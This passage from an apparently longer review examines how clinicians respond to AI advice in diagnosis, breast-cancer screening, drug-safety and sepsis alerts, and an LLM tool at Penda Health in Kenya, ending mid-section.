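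The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. Their caution was partly justified, because when the AI flagged a finding as present, it was right only 52% of the time. But the AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they probably missed some useful corrections.

Clinicians in a study of ear disease also judged first, but then accepted the AI's answer in 79% of disagreements. According to *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), they corrected 384 mistakes in 1,300 assessments and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct first answer, so its diagnosis can't have misled them in any obvious way. When clinicians rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was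 right less than a third of the time, so keeping their first answer would have been a poor general rule with an AI this accurate.

Physicians also gave up their first answers readily in an experiment with one chest-pain case. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of either a white man or a Black woman with the same symptoms. The physicians answered, then consulted GPT-4 and could revise their answers. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Committing to an answer evidently doesn't stop clinicians from accepting good advice, although a single case can't show how they would respond to bad advice.

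Whether judging first helps also depends on the task. A clinician can zoom in on an X-ray and look again for the disputed finding. A faint heart murmur is harder to confirm, especially for a student, and replaying it may only add to the doubt. In open-ended diagnosis, the AI may suggest something the clinician hadn't considered, so changing the first answer is often right.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, while residents did so in 80% or more. But confidence is a useful sign of lower reliance on the AI only if clinicians report it before they see the AI's answer. The pathology experts who were surer of their unaided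 estimates relied on the AI somewhat less, but those who were surer of their AI-aided estimates relied on it more.

One way to protect correct first answers is to show people the AI's advice only when it differs from their own. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) tested this with people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. When the AI was wrong, participants' first answer was right in 74% of cases and they kept it in 84% of those, so they caught about 62% of the AI's errors. When the AI was right, they overrode it about 4% of the time. Their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people who always saw the advice. In a clinic, this design would also save the time spent reading advice that matches the clinician's answer, but it would work only if the AI had reached its answer without seeing the clinician's.

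A second person could also give an opinion when the AI's advice changes a clinician's mind. Xu and colleagues suggest having the software request one automatically when the change is substantial. Leaving that request to the clinician may not be enough. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists who judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI than those who saw its output from the start.

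## How the AI's place in breast screening changes which cancers are missed

Clinicians in the answer-order experiments saw every case, so an AI error got through only if they failed to recognise it. In breast screening, the AI can also affect how many people read a mammogram, or whether anyone does. Screening offers unusually good evidence on this because many programmes already use double reading and missed cancers are usually found later. Doctors diagnose some between a normal result and the next screening round, which are called interval cancers, and radiologists find others at the next round.

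### Four places for the AI

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists several ways software can assist a reader. Four arrangements matter most in breast screening.

The AI draws a box around any region it classifies as suspicious. The boxes can appear after the radiologist has searched the images unaided and recorded a verdict, or they can be on the screen while she searches.

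In the third arrangement, the AI replaces one of the two readers, and any disagreement between it and the remaining reader goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate the cases that both flag for recall. In the fourth, triage, mammograms with a high risk score go to two readers and the rest go to one reader or none.

| Placement | Who can catch a cancer the AI missed | Who can catch a false alarm |
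|---|---|---|
| Marks after an unaided reading | Both readers, who search before any marks appear | The reader who sees the mark, then the consensus meeting |
| Marks during the reading | Both readers, but they search with the AI's marks in view | The readers, then the consensus meeting |
| AI replaces one reader | The one remaining reader, if the arbiters then agree with her | The arbiters |
| Triage | One reader, or nobody if the AI clears the case alone | Both readers of the high-risk list, then the consensus meeting |

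In all four, at least one person sees each false alarm, because someone has to agree before a woman is called back for tests. The AI doesn't flag a cancer it misses, so only someone who is searching the image anyway can catch it.

### Marks that appear after the radiologist has decided

Early computer-aided detection was designed for this first arrangement. According to Brady and colleagues, it relied on features that engineers had defined by hand, such as shape and texture. Clinics adopted it largely because of reader studies, in which radiologists found more cancers in selected images when they had the software's marks.

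Computer-aided detection was disappointing in ordinary practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American centres, seven of which adopted the software. After adoption, radiologists recalled more healthy women and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but radiologists did not clearly find more cancers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms. Radiologists found about four cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with the software and without it.

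The old software produced many false marks. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier British study with 1.59 false marks per case. At that rate, a radiologist reading 1,000 mammograms would have to dismiss about 1,600 marks to find perhaps eight cancers. The Google system that Warren and colleagues tested made 0.12 false marks per healthy woman.

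In *Worse in Real Life*, Drew and colleagues (2020) found that when targets were rare, people who searched with computer marks were more likely to miss targets the computer had not marked.

A newer German system interrupts much less. The radiologist reads the mammogram without marks. If she calls it normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert shows her the suspect region and prompts her to reconsider. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (PRAIM) covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

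Among the 260,739 women in the AI-supported group, 2,233 mammograms (fewer than 1%) produced such an alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The study counts all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, though in a double-reading programme the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

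These alerts can correct only the radiologist's misses, and another feature of the same software may make the AI's misses harder to catch. The software tags mammograms that look clearly unsuspicious as "normal", and radiologists can see the tag in their worklist before they open the images. In the AI-supported group, the AI tagged 59% of mammograms this way, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, whose software didn't display the tag, radiologists found the 25 cancers mentioned earlier, or 23 per 100,000.

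Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15, and radiologists chose for themselves which software to use, so this is weak evidence that the tag led to misses. If it did, a higher threshold for recall can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists in the AI-supported group recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" tags than the control group did (1.2% against 1.1%). Less thorough searching would fit better. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert, although easy images take less time anyway.

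Reading the tagged mammograms also led radiologists to recall many healthy women. They made 1,905 recalls to find those 20 cancers, or about 95 per cancer, compared with fewer than three per cancer for the accepted alerts. The researchers estimated by modelling that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group and the detection rate 16.7% higher. With radiologists reading every mammogram, the detection rate was 17.6% higher than in the control group, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7.

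The comparison behind that overall gain was uneven, because some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, which makes the software.

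### Marks in view during the search

The largest reported effect of wrong advice in mammography comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, while the screen showed a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

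Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and for very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI was wrong.

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and told participants that they came from a new AI product. They made 30% of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than software in clinical use has. A radiologist who notices frequent errors should become warier, so the experiment may understate how readily people defer to software that is nearly always right. It may also overstate deference, because participants may have been less careful knowing that no patient could come to harm. The experiment shows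 that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but a wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, so the results can't be used to estimate how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed mammograms unaided and later with a commercial AI's marks, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for the final set of 60 cases. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of them. In those 14 cases, readers found a median of 71% of the cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

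Fourteen of the 20 mammograms that the AI cleared had cancer, about the same proportion as in the whole set, so a reader who knew this would not have been reassured by a clear result. The readers seem to have trusted clear results as much as they should in ordinary screening, where such results are nearly always right.

On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, readers unexpectedly gave the all-clear more often with the AI (39% of readings) than without it (21%). These images looked suspicious to people too, and the AI's marks came with scores. AuntMinnie shows one example with three marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10% for suspicion of cancer. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall when they read unaided, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks.

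On the cancers the AI had missed, readers' fixations fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, while their sensitivity fell much more, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. Marks can still improve overall results when most of them are right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and they looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast.

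The proportion of images that show cancer also affects how people read them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling the radiologists the proportion. The table compares their decisions with those originally made on the same images in ordinary screening.

| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
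| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI marks and scores | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually sensed that cancer was common and lowered their threshold. The AI, which its developers had calibrated for ordinary screening, then led them to raise it partway again. With the AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it.

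Besides changing their threshold, the radiologists became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue when they used the AI. Their *d*′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 1.3 without the AI to 1.8 with it. The original readers scored about 2.4, perhaps because they could also see biopsy histories and reported symptoms, which the study withheld.

Small tumours accounted for most of the net loss. With the AI, the radiologists detected 15 fewer invasive cancers of up to 15 mm and six fewer larger ones. In the individual readings, they withdrew 168 flags after seeing the AI's output and added only six. About a third of the withdrawn flags were for women who had cancer.

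### When the AI replaces a reader

When AI replaces one of two readers, the other reader can still search without the AI's influence, but is the only person who can catch the cancers the AI misses. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske et al., 2026) estimated this effect in a German study of 15,356 women. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. The radiologists and the AI together found 115 cancers. The AI missed 13 of these and was the only reader to flag ten others.

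If the AI had replaced one of the radiologists, the programme would have gained the ten cancers that only the AI found and lost four or five of the 13 that it missed. It would have found more cancers overall, but the cancers gained and those put at risk were of different kinds. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were Luminal-A-like, a hormone-sensitive type that usually grows slowly. Four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors that common drugs target. The AI found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often form no distinct lump, while the average radiologist found half.

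The AI flagged eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers, and the average radiologist flagged about ten. That is too few cases to show that the AI is worse at finding aggressive cancers. Still, a screening programme that counts only the total number of cancers found could miss a drop in detection of the ones that matter most.

Replacing a reader with AI also makes arbitration more important, because a cancer that only the AI flags will be missed unless the arbitrators are persuaded the flag is right. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial tested this replacement in nearly 55,000 women. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram independently, and a flag from any of them sent the case to a consensus discussion. According to the PRAIM paper's summary, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

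Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, then compared how the discussion group responded to each kind of flag. When only one radiologist had flagged a case, the group recalled 14.2% of the women, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. When only the AI had flagged it, the group recalled 4.6%, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. The group was about three times as likely to act on a radiologist's flag, yet 19 cancers were found through the AI's flags and nine through the single radiologists' flags, from almost equal numbers of cases.

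A high cancer rate among the AI-flagged women who were recalled is weak evidence that radiologists should have recalled many more, because it reveals little about the women sent home. The AI might have flagged a few cancers that are plain on a second look and a large number of harmless shadows. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers acknowledge that the low recall rate may reflect image signs that radiologists find less obvious, rather than mistrust.

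Two other studies allow a rough comparison. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. If the AI flagged a woman for recall and double reading did not, readers reviewed her case again. The figures for Lehnen and colleagues are the results of all three readers minus those of double reading.

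| Study | Cases flagged only by the AI | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 12 |

The German readers recalled about four times as large a share of the women but found only slightly more cancers per flag. The comparison is loose because the programmes used different software on different women, but it gives some reason to doubt that the stricter groups dismissed many cancers that further tests would have found.

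The Scottish readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews. Their most common reason for dismissing a flag, given in 54% of dismissals, was that the breast hadn't noticeably changed since the previous mammogram. Four of the 11 additional cancers found through the reviews had already gone to arbitration in the routine process, where the arbiters had decided against recall.

### What arbiters dismissed

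To measure the harm from dismissals, researchers need to know what happened to the women afterwards. Warren and colleagues used past mammograms from two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up. For 45,602 women, they compared the decisions of the two original readers with those of the original first reader paired with Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules.

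Before arbitration, replacing the second reader with AI lost very few of the cancers that the original screening had found. The AI and the first reader together flagged 99.1% of them. They also flagged about 124 of the 371 cancers found later, as interval cancers or at the next round, while the two human readers had flagged about 51. Arbitration removed most of that advantage, leaving 31 of the later cancers marked for recall with the AI and 21 without it.

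The final detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader with the same version of the AI raised detection by 17.7%. The two studies used different women, but the contrast suggests how much a simulation can overstate the benefit when real arbiters make the final decision.

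In all, the arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The researchers could compare the AI's marks with the cancer's actual position in 84 of these women. In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters were right to reject the mark even though the woman had cancer or later developed it. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have distracted the arbiters or made the AI look unreliable. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had correctly marked only one.

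Earlier mammograms may also have misled the arbiters. Three quarters of the 93 women had previous images on file, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. Arbiters can compare new images with previous ones, which the AI doesn't analyse. An unchanged shadow is usually harmless, so the comparison helps them reject false alarms, but it can also lead them to reject a slow-growing cancer.

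The arbiters also correctly overturned 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (74%), or about 25 for each of the 93 cancers they dismissed. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every recall. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time fell by 36% and 44% respectively, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

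Radiologists may hold an AI's reading to a higher standard than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists in Strasbourg mammograms from 220 women, marked by a first reader. The first reader was randomly either an AI or another radiologist, and the four were sometimes told which. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

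Most of the additional corrections were of false alarms. Across AI and human first readers, the radiologists corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 misses (38%). Distrusting the AI does little to catch its misses, because the AI has marked nothing for the radiologist to doubt. The extra scrutiny also did not make up for the AI's weaker performance. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

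### Triage, and what a higher detection rate leaves out

The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

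The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists also had the AI's marks as decision support during the reading, so the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of triage.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
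| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18%. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial didn't measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

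These results make a good case for the whole arrangement of AI and radiologists. They don't show that the radiologists caught the AI's errors, because detection can rise while the catch rate for the AI's misses collapses. In this hypothetical programme, 1,000 women have cancer and the AI flags 800 of them:

| | Found by readers alone | Found by readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cancers the AI flags | 620 | 760 |
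| 200 cancers the AI misses | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 700 | 780 |

The programme finds 11% more cancers with the AI, but its readers now catch only 10% of the cancers the AI misses. They could have found 40% of those cancers unaided. The women are better off as a group, and a hospital could reasonably choose this arrangement, but it would mislead them if it said that a radiologist is there to catch what the AI overlooks.

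To calculate the real catch rate for MASAI, researchers would need to know how many women with cancer had low AI scores and how many of those the single reader recalled. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, just over half of those interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two. Many would probably have been missed anyway, because two readers had already missed them, but the rule gives the fewest human readings to the cancers that the AI is least likely to detect.

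Triage may also lower radiologists' threshold for recalling women on the high-risk list, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect, and raise it for women on the low-risk list. Overall specificity in MASAI was the same in both trial groups, but radiologists could still have recalled more women from one list and fewer from the other.

Simulations can't settle this either. de Vries and colleagues modelled triage in which the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader that a mammogram is normal. This cut reading work by 37% and lost none of the cancers that routine screening had found. But the first readers in the data knew a colleague would look at every case after them. They might search differently if they knew the AI would be the only other check on most mammograms.

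Follow-up should supply some of the missing evidence. The ScreenTrustCAD researchers plan to count interval cancers among the women whose AI flags the consensus group dismissed, and the PRAIM researchers plan to do the same for rejected alerts. Both analyses concern correct AI flags that people overruled. Warren and colleagues hope that EDITH, a British trial of AI tools in breast screening, will use what they learned about arbitration. EDITH could also measure how often readers catch cancers the AI misses if it recorded the AI's score for every cancer, including those found after a normal result, and compared readers who had seen that score with readers who had not.

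## How the number and timing of alerts affect which ones clinicians act on

An alert usually reaches someone who is busy with something else, such as a doctor halfway through a prescription or a nurse with another patient, and it can't help unless they stop and read it. AI marks on a mammogram, by contrast, appear on an image the radiologist is already studying.

Much of the research concerns drug-safety alerts, which appear when a doctor's order could cause a drug interaction, exceeds the usual dose or could trigger a known allergy. Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but they provide a long record of how clinicians respond to automated warnings. They also reverse the usual roles, because the software checks the doctor's decision. She can usually dismiss the warning, so it prevents a mistake only if she acts on it.

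### Three ways an alert system can fail

An alert system can fail when a doctor follows a false alert (an error of commission), dismisses a true one (a wrongful override), or assumes a dangerous order is safe because no alert appeared (an error of omission). Changing the alert threshold can't fix all three, because a threshold that catches more dangerous orders also produces more false alerts, which give doctors more reason to dismiss the true ones.

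*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and co-authors, 2017) measured the effects of wrong and missing alerts. In the experiment, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, the share of students who missed a prescribing error was 38 percentage points lower with correct alerts than with no decision support. When the software failed to flag the error, the share was 33 points higher than with no decision support. False alerts misled 66% of the students in the simpler cases and 52% in the complex ones.

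Students were therefore more likely to miss an error when the software failed to flag it than when they had no software. If the benefit of an alert and the harm of a missing one stayed the same whatever the software's quality, the software would have to flag at least 47% of prescribing errors to prevent more misses than it caused. In practice, people would probably rely less on a system if they noticed that it missed half of all errors. The participants were also students, and no real patients were at risk.

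### When clinicians are right to override an alert

Clinicians have dismissed most drug-safety alerts for decades. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the early research and reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

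More recent override rates are at the high end. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covered about 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. The system produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, so a doctor who ordered ten drugs would see about 32 alerts.

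These rates are often cited as evidence of alert fatigue, but a high override rate may be correct behaviour if most of the alerts are false or irrelevant. To find out, researchers have to judge the overrides themselves. Poly and colleagues include a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues in which clinicians overrode drug-allergy alerts and kidney-related dosing alerts at almost the same rate. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. For every 100 alerts, this gives:

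| | Allergy alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 23 | 22 |
| Overridden appropriately | 71 | 9 |
| Overridden inappropriately | 6 | 69 |
| Share of true alerts that clinicians acted on | 79% | 24% |

The last row assumes that every alert the clinicians accepted was true. If so, they accepted most of the important allergy alerts but missed three quarters of the important kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only the override rate would not see this difference and would think both types of alert had the same problem.

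Even clinicians who override many alerts may usually be right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

Such judgements are hard to compare across studies because each research team wrote its own criteria. This may help explain why reviewers called anywhere from 0% to 95% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected. The judgements also don't show whether clinicians read the alerts, because a clinician who dismisses every alert unread will usually be right if most of the alerts are false.

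False alerts may also lead clinicians to dismiss alerts unread. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians miss the ones that could prevent harm. Its method uses records that a patient has tolerated a drug to find false allergy alerts. Removing those alerts would spare doctors some unnecessary interruptions without hiding warnings about drugs the patient has never taken.

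Clinicians can keep responding to an alert for years if it is specific enough. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) followed an alert about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down more slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% for patients who hadn't. They seem to have weighed the patient's history, although that history doesn't rule out later harm. Acceptance also varied by setting. Emergency staff accepted 96% of the alerts, while family and internal medicine doctors accepted 48%.

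Alert systems can be worthwhile even when clinicians dismiss most of the alerts. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of the evidence on patient safety, found moderately strong evidence that drug-related decision support reduces medication errors, despite high override rates. It also lists dependence on alerts among the unintended effects, which is consistent with Lyell's results.

### Sepsis alerts

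Sepsis is harder to check than a drug allergy, because the doctor can't simply look up whether the patient has it. The best-known test of a sepsis alert concerns a model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Wong, Otles and colleagues evaluated it at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). About 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 33% of those stays (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83% of the others unflagged (its specificity). For 1,000 stays, that means:

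| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts, or about one in eight, are true. The absence of an alert is almost uninformative, since 47 of the 819 patients without one (5.7%) have sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. Staff who relaxed when there was no alert would be relying on that very small difference in risk. The Epic model's share of true alerts is also well below the 47% that Lyell's figures suggest prescribing software would need, though diagnosing sepsis and checking prescriptions are different tasks.

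Many of the true alerts also came too late to be useful. Wong and colleagues found that only 7% of all sepsis patients had both missed timely antibiotics and been flagged by the model, which is about five of the 23 true alerts in the table. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 181 alerts, they would spend around 15 hours, or three hours for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up. The study shows why staff might ignore the alerts, but it measured only the model's performance, not how often staff ignored them.

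TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, gave clinicians a more definite task. When it flagged a patient, a doctor or other qualified clinician opened a page in the record and confirmed or dismissed the suspicion of sepsis. Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The system flagged 82% of sepsis cases.

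In a companion study of 6,877 sepsis patients, Adams and colleagues found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. But the researchers didn't assign patients to quick or slow confirmation. Clinicians may confirm sooner when the sepsis is more typical or the ward is quieter, and either could improve survival without the alert. The confirmation rate measures how often clinicians agreed with the alert, so it would also include any false alerts they accepted.

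The comparison with Epic also cannot show how much of the difference came from the workflow and how much from the model. TREWS found far more of the sepsis cases, and clinicians may have opened its alerts because they were right more often. STAT News reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its model since the Michigan study and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. So the one-in-eight figure describes an older version at one hospital, although the same arithmetic applies to any alert for an uncommon condition.

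### Interrupting, reminding and blocking

A correct alert may reach the wrong person, or reach the right person before she can act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for doctors to verify the drugs a patient was taking at home. If the doctor opens that part of the record before the pharmacist has finished with it, the prompt appears and she can only dismiss it. She may later dismiss a similar prompt that she should act on.

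Many hospitals sort alerts into tiers so that only the most serious ones interrupt. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-tier system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. After a reminder, doctors could issue the prescription unchanged. After a warning, they had to revise it or justify it in writing. At the mandatory level, they couldn't issue it without revising it.

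| Level | Prescriptions flagged in 2024 | Share not issued after review |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Reminders changed almost nothing, though they took doctors little time. The comparison between levels exaggerates their effect, because the rules at each level covered different problems. Across all levels, for example, the hospital stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but under 2% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. Doctors can correct a wrong dose quickly, but may have to rethink the whole plan when a drug doesn't match the diagnosis.

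The study also counts every flagged prescription as irrational, so it can't show how often the software was wrong. That matters most at the mandatory level, where the block stops a doctor from overriding false alerts as well as true ones, and she may have to change a sound prescription to get it through.

More alerts didn't make these doctors less responsive, at least at first. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the rules on children's doses of a common nasal spray. Flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. The hospital stopped 22% of all flagged prescriptions in March and 40% in May. The new alerts concerned a simple dosing mistake, which doctors usually corrected. By December, the share of flagged prescriptions that the hospital stopped had fallen to 33%.

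When a pharmacist was online, the system also sent them, for a second check, any prescription that a doctor had defended after a warning. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. About one in five of the 1,384 prescriptions sent for this review timed out.

Another option is to interrupt only when the clinician's judgement conflicts with a strong AI finding, as the German screening software does after a radiologist calls a mammogram normal.

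### AI Consult at Penda Health

The fullest evidence on alerts from an LLM comes from Penda Health, which runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. They train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what these officers enter in the patient's record.

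In the first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians used it mainly for difficult or unclear cases and might skip it when a case looked familiar, so a clinician who was confident but mistaken would have had no reason to ask for advice.

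When clinicians did ask for the AI's advice, they didn't filter it well. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and the clinician fully or partly followed it in 67 of them (58%). The clinicians' own first notes contained a safety problem in 547 visits, and the AI's advice led them to reduce or remove the risk in only 118 of those (22%).

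Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases of harmful advice, they found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Part of the gap may simply arise because a clinician can "follow" such advice without changing anything, but has to revise her plan to follow a useful correction.

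### How the second version decides when to interrupt

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs without a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model. The fields cover the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. The model returns one of three signals:

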